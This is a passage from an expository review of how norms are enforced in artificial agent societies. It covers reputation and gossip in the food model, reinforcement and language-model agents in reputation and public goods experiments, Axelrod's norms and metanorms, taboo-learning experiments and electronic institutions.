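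The gap is wider in Hales's version, at 437 units with gossip. He suspected that the order in which agents act was responsible. In the original, several agents could attack the same eater at once. In his version, agents act in turn, so the victim loses its food to the first successful attacker and the others no longer have a reason to attack it. Hales also picked the next agent at random each time, so some acted twice in a round and others not at all. He did not investigate how these changes weaken reputation.

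Reputation changes the norm itself as well as its results. The designed norm was "do not attack an agent that is eating its own food", but the agents now follow "do not attack such an agent unless you believe it is a cheater". Saam and Harrer pointed out that nobody prescribed the norm to the cheaters, so strictly speaking only the norm-followers violate it, when they rob a cheater. In their version, norm-followers could also punish attackers and gained richer food by doing so. This put them ahead of blind agents but not of strategic ones.

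Norm-followers also need a rule for when to retaliate. Squazzoni's review of *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, a 2002 book by Conte and Paolucci, describes two of the rules they tried. "Rational" retaliators attack a known cheater only if it is not stronger, while "quasi-rational" ones attack it regardless. The rational rule did better when there were as many cheaters as norm-followers, but Castelfranchi and colleagues found that the quasi-rational rule did better in every unequal mix. They also found that norm-followers did better on more crowded grids. When Conte and Paolucci later let the agents reproduce, norm-followers outgrew cheaters only if offspring inherited their parents' knowledge of other agents.

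### Judging whole groups

Even with gossip, norm-followers learn about a cheater only after it has robbed one of them. Hales removed this limit by letting agents judge whole groups. Every agent has a permanent, visible colour, and norm-followers keep one mark for each colour instead of one for each agent. If a red agent robs a norm-follower, the victim treats all red agents as cheaters from then on and passes this on to its neighbours.

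The results with gossip were:

| How norm-followers classify others | Cheaters' strength | Norm-followers' strength | Attacks by norm-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As individuals | 4,317 | 3,880 | 1,489 |
| Ten random groups | 4,286 | 3,820 | 2,400 |
| Ten uniform groups | 3,906 | 4,370 | 1,874 |
| Two uniform groups | 3,730 | 4,559 | 2,025 |
| Two groups, one agent swapped from each | 4,146 | 3,993 | 2,561 |

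When every group consisted of only cheaters or only norm-followers, the norm-followers finished ahead, but only with gossip. A single robbery exposed five cheaters if there were ten groups, and all 25 if there were two. Without gossip, the cheaters still led by 4,281 to 3,960, even with two groups.

The advantage disappears when colour does not predict behaviour. A random group of five has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing no cheater, so every colour soon has a bad reputation. Norm-followers then treat everyone as a strategic agent would. Swapping one agent from each of the two large groups was enough to produce the same outcome.

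The swap did more damage than the norm-followers' strength shows. They had 3,993 units, slightly more than the 3,880 they got by judging individuals, but they kept that strength because they stopped following the norm. They made 2,561 attacks instead of 1,489, and inequality among them rose from 711 to 1,791, close to the 1,880 of a society made up entirely of strategic agents.

Hales traced how this can start from one offence. Suppose that all agents follow the norm except one, which is red:

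1. The cheater robs a blue norm-follower, which marks red as a cheating colour.
2. The blue agent meets a different red agent, which has never cheated, and attacks it while it is eating its own food.
3. This red victim marks blue as a cheating colour. It may now attack blue agents that had nothing to do with the matter.
4. A green agent hears from the blue one that reds are cheaters, and robs a red agent. Its victim marks green.

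One theft has given three colours a bad reputation, although nobody lied. Each victim correctly reports an attack without checking why it happened. Agents also ignore reports from any colour they have marked, so the red victim cannot clear its name with the blue agent. Because marks are permanent, the number of colours with a bad reputation can only grow. Hales observed that a group could keep its good reputation only if its members spared even those they believed to be cheaters. His agents cannot do that because they do not know what others think of their own group.

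In further runs with ten uniform groups, norm-followers gained a larger advantage when they outnumbered the cheaters and lost when the cheaters outnumbered them.

### Agents that have to learn what a good name is worth

The agents in the food model act on reputations because they are programmed to. A reinforcement learner has to discover that a good reputation benefits it, and Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, found that it often fails to. Their ten agents play a prisoner's dilemma with a new random partner each round. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Each agent sees whether its partner is labelled good or bad.

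A central observer updates the labels using a designed norm called stern judging. Agents get a good label if they cooperate with a good partner or defect against a bad one, and a bad label otherwise. If everyone cooperates only with good partners, no agent gains by deviating. Models in which agents imitate successful neighbours predict about 70 per cent cooperation with these payoffs.

Anastassacos and colleagues used Q-learners, which keep estimating how much reward each action eventually brings and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. After 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each, these agents cooperated hardly more than they did under a norm that labels everyone bad. Even when the recipient gained ten times what the cooperator gave up, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent.

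The reason is that a good label has no value until other agents act on it. Early in training, agents behave roughly at random, so they treat good and bad partners alike. Defecting then saves an agent 1 each time without reducing what it receives later. Once all agents have learned to defect, one that tries cooperating loses 1 and gets nothing for its good label. The observer applies the designed norm correctly throughout, but the labels don't affect how agents act.

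Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add agents with a fixed rule, "cooperate only with good partners". When these made up 20 per cent of the population, the learners reliably adopted the same rule. The second was to change the reward so that an agent also earns what its strategy would earn against a copy of itself, which is 4 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff in the real encounter by only 1, so it earns more than defecting, whatever the partner does, once the imagined encounter with the copy makes up more than a fifth of the reward.

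This second remedy raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent. It gives agents a reason to cooperate but does not define the labels, and some agents learned to cooperate with "bad" partners and defect against "good" ones. Combining the changed reward with only 5 per cent of fixed agents produced at least 90 per cent cooperation.

The task is harder without a central observer. Anastassacos and colleagues had a randomly chosen agent judge each encounter, without a reward for doing so. Learners did not cooperate on their own. When half the population consisted of fixed agents, the learners still cooperated with each other only 30 per cent of the time. With the changed reward as well, cooperation reached 80 per cent. In about three quarters of cases, the learners settled on a simpler norm than stern judging, under which agents are good if they cooperate and bad if they defect, regardless of the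 partner. Much of this cooperation was designed, because half the agents had a fixed rule and the rest had an altered reward.

More recent research has continued in this direction. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a 2025 method called LR2 scales each agent's reward by its reputation, so a good reputation is valuable by design. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) gave learners a fixed norm for judging others and let them see which group a partner belongs to. They found that inequality can emerge even when agents cooperate. A high cooperation rate can therefore hide discrimination, just as the strength figures hid the collapse of Hales's norm.

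### Language-model agents that gossip

Language models can already use the concept of reputation, so a designer can describe the reputation system in words. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, with 20 agents driven by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They prompted some agents to be public-spirited and others to be self-interested. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short opinion of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and another on how others probably saw the agent itself. It then decided whether to gossip and whether to keep the partner as a contact.

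The agents faced three dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and investments in which a trustee could break its promise. Ren and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The shares of cooperative choices at the end, averaged over five runs, were:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
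| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no recorded reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Here, unlike in the food model, private experience accounts for nearly all of the effect and gossip adds little. This is probably because an agent that has met a cheater once can refuse to deal with it again. Agents with low scores did become isolated. In the food model, agents on the crowded grid can't choose their neighbours, so a warning is more useful.

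In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of the agents' gossip was positive, such as praise for a neighbour's remarkable outlook, which does little to warn others about free-riders. People, by contrast, often gossip to complain.

Only agents with the full system had to reflect regularly on how others saw them. Some of the improvement may come from this repeated reminder to behave well, rather than from the consequences of a bad reputation. A control group whose agents reflect on their image but never learn anyone else's score would help separate the two effects.

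Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. They told every agent to maximise its own long-term gain. In their main game, the same two agents never met twice, so no one could repay a favour directly. In each round, a donor could give up *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. The recipient broadcast a comment on the donor to the whole community, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Donors and recipients swapped roles and got new partners for the next round.

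Zhu and colleagues worked out when a selfish agent should cooperate. Suppose that others help only those who have never refused to help, and that an agent values a unit of payoff in the next round at γ units today, where γ is at most 1. If it always helps, starting now, its total payoff is

−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²).

If it refuses, it saves *c* but never receives help again, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore at least as good whenever γ is at least *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the agent must value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. This requires honest reports and a game with no known last round. If agents know which round is last, they all refuse in it, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even when these conditions hold, a society in which everyone ignores gossip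 and refuses to help is stable too.

Without gossip, a selfish agent should never help. Agents driven by DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never did, but those driven by GPT-4o mini helped 36 per cent of the time. With gossip, cooperation improved across the eight models tested, and agents gradually shut out those who persistently refused to help. Simple good-or-bad labels worked less well than comments in ordinary language. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained for step-by-step reasoning cooperated only when a good reputation was to their advantage, while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it was not.

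These results make it harder to tell how much cooperation reputation produces. GPT-4o mini helped in more than a third of cases where it had nothing to gain, so gossip can't account for all of its cooperation. The same model cooperated only 9 per cent of the time in Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma without reputations, so the starting level depends heavily on the game and the instructions. Reasoning models provide a clearer test because their cooperation follows the incentives, but it should also stop when the incentives are removed.

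### False reports, new names and permanent labels

In the original food model, agents never lie or make mistakes. Conte and Paolucci later added lies and mistakes to the gossip. In this version, a norm-follower records both good and bad names and may mistake a cheater for a norm-follower, for example when the cheater held back only out of self-interest. Agents also make copying errors, and if two neighbours contradict each other, they believe one at random.

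Undeserved good reputations helped cheaters a great deal, more than undeserved bad ones hurt norm-followers. According to Squazzoni, Conte and Paolucci concluded that agents should pass on bad news about others even when it is uncertain, but good news only when it is certain. Giardini and colleagues report that norm-followers lose everything they gained from reputation if cheaters bluff and favourable errors spread.

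The advice to spread uncertain bad news is safe only if the news concerns individuals, because a false accusation then exposes just one agent to attack. When agents judge by colour, the same accusation exposes up to 25 agents, and each innocent victim may give another colour a bad reputation. Designers who let agents generalise therefore need a stricter standard of evidence than Conte and Paolucci's rule.

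Agents can also check whether an informant is reliable. The norm-followers of 1998 ignored anyone they had marked as a cheater. Giardini and colleagues describe Repage, a later system by Jordi Sabater and colleagues that rates agents separately as sellers and as informants. If a buyer hears that a seller is good and then has a good experience with it, the informant's rating rises as well. Zhu and colleagues' agents compared gossip with their own experience, and cooperation survived both untruthful messages and groups of agents that colluded in their gossip. Such checks work best when agents have plenty of experience of their own, but agents also need gossip least in that situation.

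Holding informants accountable for their reports can backfire. Giardini and colleagues describe a simulated industrial district in which firms looked for good suppliers and some firms lied about them. In one version, each report named its source, so a firm could retaliate against an informant that misled it. In the other, reports were anonymous. For the same share of liars, product quality was higher with anonymous reports. Honest firms, as well as liars, may have feared retaliation when reports were signed.

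Even truthful agents may keep quiet if reporting takes effort, which makes reporting a social dilemma of its own. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018), in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, modelled recipients for whom it takes effort to report what a donor did. Cooperation survived if reporting took little effort and donors could guess fairly accurately beforehand whether a recipient would report. Helping someone who keeps silent does not improve a donor's reputation, so donors prefer to help those who report, and this help makes up for the effort of reporting. Cooperation survived under only two norms, stern judging and the milder simple standing. Under simple standing, anyone who cooperates is good, and refusing to help a bad agent is excusable.

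A cheater can escape its reputation by changing its name. Sellers with bad ratings tend to drop out of online markets, as Giardini and colleagues note, but they can come back under another identity. Agents in the food model can't do this because each keeps one identity throughout. If they could, norm-followers who presume innocence would give every returning cheater another chance to rob each of them. If norm-followers presumed guilt instead, they would rob each other from the first round and nobody would observe the norm.

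A compromise is to trust newcomers with little at first. In an example of how Repage works, a buyer hears praise for a seller but gets conflicting reports about whether the informant is reliable, so it tries a low-risk purchase first. In a system by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh, cheaters' reputations fell rapidly while those of cooperative agents rose slowly and steadily. A new identity in such a system is of little use until its owner has behaved well for some time, but honest newcomers have to go through the same trial period.

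Permanent labels cause the opposite problem, because an agent with a bad name has no reason to improve. In Hales's model, a single mistake would give an agent, or its whole colour, a bad name for the rest of the run. The labels in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments change after every encounter, so an agent labelled bad can regain a good label by cooperating with a good agent. This also corrects wrong labels, which the experimenters deliberately assigned one time in a thousand. For online markets, the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas suggested deleting all ratings except the latest. Sellers with a long record of good ratings can cheat a few customers before their score suffers, but a seller with only one visible rating cannot.

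Changeable labels alone would not have stopped bad reputations from spreading between Hales's groups. His victims count every attack on an owner as cheating, even if the attacker meant it as retaliation. Stern judging excuses retaliation only if those who judge agree that the target deserved it, and the red agent that never cheated has no reason to agree that it did. A public record of each agent's own acts would settle whether a target deserved retaliation, but it would require a central observer that everyone trusts.

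## Punishment by other agents

Gossip lets agents avoid a cheater or stop sparing it. Neither response helps in a public goods game, because a free-rider gets its share of the pool whatever the others think of it. Contributors can still use sanctions to reduce a free-rider's payoff, but this creates a second social dilemma, because sanctioning also reduces the punisher's payoff, while agents that leave the punishing to others still benefit from it.

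### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built the best-known model of this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each of his 20 agents has two traits: boldness, its readiness to defect, and vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight values between 0 and 1, set at random at the start.

Every agent gets one opportunity to defect per round. The opportunity comes with a known chance *S* of being seen by each of the other agents, which the program draws afresh each time from between 0 and 1. An agent defects if its boldness is higher than *S*. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and list its payoffs:

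| Event | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
| Defecting | +3 |
| Another agent defects | −1 |
| Being punished, per punisher | −9 |
| Punishing a defector | −2 |

If the other agents have an average vengefulness of *V*, a defection brings the defector an expected payoff of

3 − 9 × 19 × *S* × *V*.

With a 0.2 chance of being seen and a vengefulness of 0.1, the expected payoff from defecting is 3 − 3.42 = −0.42. Even mild vengefulness makes this defection a net loss on average, because 19 agents may all punish the same act.

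However, Axelrod's agents don't make this calculation. Their traits stay fixed, and the population changes through selection. After four rounds, agents whose total score is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the others leave one. The program then adds or removes random agents to bring the population back to 20, and small random mutations change about one trait per generation.

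Under this rule, an agent's success depends on its score relative to the others. The defection in the example takes 1 point from every other agent, and punishing it takes an average of 0.04 more (2 × 0.2 × 0.1). The defector loses 0.42 points while each other agent loses an average of 1.04, which puts the defector 0.62 ahead. Boldness can therefore spread even when each bold act loses points for the agent that commits it.

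Vengefulness also does badly by the same standard. An agent that punishes one defector overtakes it, since the punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9, but falls 2 behind everyone else. If it punishes all 19 others, it loses 38 while each of them loses 9. Because boldness is fixed for life in this model, punishment cannot reform a defector and can only leave it with fewer offspring. The next generation then contains fewer bold agents, which helps the descendants of punishers and non-punishers alike. An agent that never punishes gets the same benefit without the loss from punishing, so vengefulness declines, and once it is low enough, boldness takes over.

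Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations and got three completely different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. In his second model, when an agent ignores a defection, others may see it do so, with the same chance *S*. Each witness may punish that agent, which again lowers the witness's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. One trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment.

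An agent still saves 2 by ignoring a defection, but 18 others may now punish it for doing so, with an expected loss of 9 × 18 × *S* × *V*. With the same values as before, that loss is 3.24, so the agent now loses less by punishing. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations in nearly all of their 1,000 runs. When they continued the runs to a million generations, the norm collapsed in most of them.

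The norm's success brings this about. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when hardly anyone can see. If the chance of being seen is 0.01, ignoring a defection lowers an agent's payoff by 1.62 on average, even if everyone else is fully vengeful, while punishing it lowers the payoff by 2. Often nobody defects at all. All agents then earn the same, so selection has nothing to act on and vengefulness drifts at random. When a bold mutant eventually appears, there may be too few punishers left to stop it.

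Galan and Izquierdo also varied settings that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily, and ran these versions for up to 200,000 generations:

| Version of the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings | Established early, usually collapsed later |
| Mutation rate cut from 1 to 0.1 per cent | Collapsed much sooner, and recovered less often |
| Cost and penalty of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly |
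| Parents chosen by contests between random pairs | Collapsed quickly |
| Payoff for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Established in almost all runs |

The third version is arguably the most realistic. In Axelrod's model an agent can lose up to 171 points a round for defecting, and up to 3,078, eighteen times as much, for ignoring the defections of others. In real life, people who complain when a colleague is late for a meeting seldom complain about those who kept quiet.

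In this model, a norm lasts longer if agents are regularly tempted to break it. Raising the payoff for defecting keeps agents a little bolder, so some defections remain visible and agents who ignore them get caught. This keeps vengefulness high.

Axelrod's first conclusion, that punishment alone does not sustain cooperation if it lowers the punisher's payoff, still holds. His second holds only for a limited time under his own settings, and some reasonable alternatives reverse it. Galan and Izquierdo also doubted that the norm could last if the two kinds of punishment were not linked, because agents that obeyed the norm but left enforcement to others would then gain an advantage. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, however, generally supported Axelrod's results and found that giving agents separate probabilities for punishing defectors and non-punishers worked better than linking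 them.

Axelrod's selection rule copies the strategies of successful agents, which is difficult in real software because an agent's strategy is normally private, especially if the agent belongs to another owner. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015) replaces this copying with individual learning. It also lets agents punish a non-punisher only if they observed the original defection, since otherwise they could not know there was anything to punish.

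### Learning what the group punishes

Axelrod decided in advance what counted as a defection. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead built reinforcement learners that find out what to punish by watching what others punish.

One of their two games takes place in a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so agents do best if they all plant the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would rather leave it to others. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted and usually turns grey after eating, which makes free-riders easy to spot.

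Agents can zap each other at short range. The first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

All agents receive a record of every time one agent could have zapped another, including what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Not firing counts as approval. Each agent uses this record to train a neural network classifier to predict whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The agent receives a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore built in an incentive to punish what the group punishes, without specifying which behavior that should be.

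On average over 20 runs, these agents planted more than half the field in a single colour, and they earned more than ordinary learners even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The results were similar over 10 runs of the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The agents achieved this by changing whom they zapped. Their total number of zaps was about the same as among ordinary learners in the berry game, and higher in the cleaning game.

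Vinitsky and colleagues then tested two variations of the design in the cleaning game. Agents that could learn only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full record. When the classifiers kept learning throughout the run, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. To avoid this, the researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million time steps in the main experiments.

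The researchers could not establish why continued learning does harm. One explanation they offer is that agents stop committing a forbidden act once the group punishes it reliably. The classifier then receives no new examples and stops identifying the act as forbidden, so agents start committing it again. This would resemble the collapse in Axelrod's model, where vengefulness drifts because nobody defects. Freezing the classifier prevents this loss, but agents then cannot recognise norms that emerge later.

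### A pointless rule as practice

If enforcement weakens when no one breaks the rules, an extra rule for agents to break might help maintain it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the related idea that a pointless rule gives learners more practice at enforcing rules in general.

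Each of their populations has 12 learners, eight of which play at a time in episodes of 1,000 steps. The agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry is worth 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and has great difficulty working out which one poisoned it.

The experimenters compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry is forbidden. In the second, the poisonous berry is taboo, and the other agents see an agent that eats it change colour, though it can't see this itself. The third also makes one harmless berry taboo, with the same consequences. An agent that fires at another loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked as a taboo-breaker, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Eating a taboo berry worth 4 points therefore loses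 points on average if the chance of being punished for it is above about one in nine.

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries only when there was a taboo against eating them, because the punishment came soon enough after eating for them to connect the two. They first became better at punishing marked agents, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries.

Adding the pointless taboo sped up both steps. Agents with both taboos at first ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more than agents with one taboo, but they later ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. According to Köster and colleagues, this happens because chasing and hitting an offender works the same way for any taboo, while an agent has to learn compliance separately for each berry. Practice at enforcing the pointless rule therefore also improves enforcement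 of the useful one.

They divided training into ten periods and trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of taboos. Groups with the pointless taboo earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These groups had no significant advantage in the other periods. The extra punishment is a pure loss to the group, and agents need less practice once they have learned to enforce the useful rule.

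Two further results support the explanation. With only the useful taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant. The experimenters also took agents out of training and put them in an empty room with a single berry or marked agent. Those trained with both taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and more inclined to avoid the poison.

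An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that some populations with only one taboo stopped punishing innocent agents and later started again, but no population with two taboos did. The pointless rule also tended to help more when the poison took longer to act or there were more kinds of berry, although the trend was uneven.

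These experiments show how hard it can be for agents to learn enforcement even when they are rewarded for it. They provide little evidence about whether agents will punish others at a loss to themselves, because the designers give them 15 points for every correct punishment. The berry game is also not a social dilemma, since food is plentiful and an agent that avoids the poison benefits itself.

### Language-model agents with the option to punish

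A language-model agent starts with a concept of punishment and does not have to learn it by practicing with a beam. In 2024, Ilya Horiguchi and colleagues ran Axelrod's game with language-model agents that talked to each other, and reported that metanorms arose from the conversations. This was an early demonstration that such agents can arrive at a rule about enforcement without a designer writing it. But Axelrod's work has been famous for decades, so the model behind the agents may well have learned the idea of metanorms in training.

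Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapting an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues did with people in 2006. Seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups. Each agent has 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the group divides it equally. Only one of the groups lets its members reward and punish each other after contributing.

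Agents get another 20 tokens for the second stage. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. If nobody sanctions anyone, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions, and one of them keeps its 20 tokens. After subtracting its share of what those tokens would have earned in the pool, it gains about 15.4. If the other six each spend one token on punishing it, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five do so, it loses 15 and comes out slightly ahead. Because punishing uses up a token, each of the six has a reason to leave the punishing to the others.

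The prompt explained the rules and gave agents the history of play, but did not tell them what to aim for. Every group consisted of copies of the same model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| Players | Mean contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
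| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
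| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, all of which contributed less than the four ordinary models. Groups of o1-mini agents did worst, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. When explaining their choices, these agents often pointed out that keeping their tokens maximised their own payoff when nobody could punish them. Agents in the cooperative groups talked more about raising the group's earnings and influencing others' choices.

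Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself produce cooperation, and may undermine it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less so, because o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. At low effort it mostly contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened, which is not free-riding but shows little strategy. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort also come from a single run each, compared with five for the others.

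The experiment dates from early 2025, and models have changed a great deal since, so its ranking is mainly of historical interest. But the ranking is consistent with the split between reasoning and ordinary models that Zhu and colleagues found in 2026. If reasoning models follow incentives, their behaviour should depend heavily on whether a society's sanctions are large enough, and designers can check that in advance.

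The ordinary models cooperated without much punishment. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. It is unclear whether so little punishment would deter a free-rider, because the ordinary models never free-rode. An agent that kept all its tokens would have lost some rewards but faced little punishment.

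### Excessive punishment and revenge

In this game, punishment reduces the group's total wealth, whereas a reward only moves one token from one agent to another. A punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so the group loses 4. Agents running o3-mini at high effort contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had sanctioned anyone. They actually earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o's agents earned the most (48 tokens), although Llama's contributed 5 tokens more on average.

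Mistaken punishments add to a group's losses. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, the group loses 20 points when a punishment is justified and 55 when it is not, because nobody then gets the 35 points that the target loses. Learners mostly stop punishing innocent agents early in training because the punisher also loses 20 points. This correction would not work where agents disagree about who is innocent, as in Hales's feuds between colours, because each side believes its punishments are justified.

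An agent that is punished may take revenge on the punisher, but the experiments above largely prevent this. Axelrod's agents punish only defectors and those who ignore defectors, so they never retaliate against a punisher for punishing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers in every round, so an agent could not tell later who had punished it. If identities were stable, the prospect of revenge would make punishing riskier, and fewer agents would be willing to do it. The figures from these experiments are therefore probably too favourable to punishment.

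An agent that understands why it was punished may have less reason to take revenge, and is better able to change its behaviour. *Punish and Voice* compared three versions of a public goods game, in which players could punish, send a message about the norm, or both. People in a laboratory and simulated agents both played the game. The agents weighed their own interest against how salient the norm seemed, much like the internalisers of Villatoro and colleagues. Punishment raised cooperation when it came with a statement of the norm. Axelrod's agents could not use such a message, because nothing they experience changes their boldness.

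### Enforcing a harmful rule

In 1992 the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The "anything else" matters to designers because if agents punish whoever breaks a rule, and also punish those who fail to punish, each agent does best to obey, whether or not the rule does any good.

Axelrod's metanorms game shows this with a small change to the payoffs. Suppose the forbidden act earns an agent 10 points and gives each of the other 19 agents 1 point, instead of taking 1 from them. Each act then adds 29 points to the society's total. But if all agents are fully vengeful, an agent that commits the act falls behind the others whenever the chance of being seen is above 9/169, or about 5 per cent. At that level of visibility, an agent also loses far more points by ignoring the act than by punishing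 it. The agents would therefore suppress nearly all of these acts, leaving everyone worse off.

The learners in Köster and colleagues' experiment could not tell a useful taboo from a pointless one either. Breaking either taboo led to the same mark and the same punishment, so agents learned to avoid the harmless berry along with the poisonous one. They lost little by doing so because there was plenty of other food, but they would have lost more if the taboo had been on a staple food.

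In the field of coloured berries, some groups settled on a poor norm that no designer had built in. Vinitsky and colleagues found that if agents happened to plant a lot of blue early in training and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. The agents then enforced the norm, although each would have been better off with red or green. A blue field still fed them better than an uncoordinated one, and an agent that switched to its favourite colour risked punishment. The norm was mostly stable once established, but the groups with the most blue drifted slightly away from it later in training, perhaps because no agent preferred blue.

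## Enforcement by an institution

When agents enforce a norm themselves, each punisher bears a loss that the others avoid and may face revenge. An institution can enforce the norm instead. In this section, "institution" means a body with its own rules, separate from the agents it regulates, that monitors their behavior and decides the consequences. The agents usually all contribute resources to enforcement, including for monitoring when nobody cheats.

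### Blocking a move or punishing it

Electronic institutions are software versions of bodies such as auction houses, built for agents that belong to different owners. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that can run any such institution from a written specification. The specification divides the institution's business into scenes. For each scene, it lists the roles, the messages each role may send at each stage, and the scenes an agent may move to next.

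In their example, traders enter a meeting room and tell a trade manager what they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the manager opens a trading room, where each trader becomes either a buyer or a seller. Traders can't talk to each other directly. Each has a governor, a program belonging to the institution that handles all its messages. A bid goes through these steps:

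1. The buyer sends the bid to its governor.
2. The governor passes it to the scene manager, which checks it against the rules and the current state of the auction.
3. If the bid is valid, the scene manager records it and sends it to the recipients' governors, which deliver it.
4. If the bid is invalid, nobody receives it, and the buyer's governor reports the failure.

In a sample run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for zero units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejected the bid.

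This is regimentation, and it suits prohibitions better than obligations. AMELI records what each trader owes. Accepting an offer creates a duty to pay, and paying removes it. But a message filter can only block forbidden messages, so it cannot make a trader pay.

*Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) describes an institution that sanctions agents after they violate a norm. The institution lets agents act, then compares the record with a list of situations that should not occur. When it finds one, it registers a violation, and an enforcer employed by the institution must respond. If an agent smokes during a meeting, for example, the enforcer deducts 50 credits from the agent's account. A norm can also specify repairs, which are actions that put the system right.

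The institution can also record a violation when an enforcer fails to act. This resembles Axelrod's metanorm, but the duty to punish falls only on appointed enforcers. Designers could add more enforcers to watch the existing ones, though eventually they have to trust programs they wrote themselves.

An agent facing a sanction can still break the norm and pay the 50 credits. Criado, Argente and colleagues argue in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions* that designers should sometimes want this, because an agent may break a rule to help the organisation. Regimentation rules out such exceptions unless the designer has written them in, so the starving agent cannot take another's food.

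### Ostrom's principles in simulation

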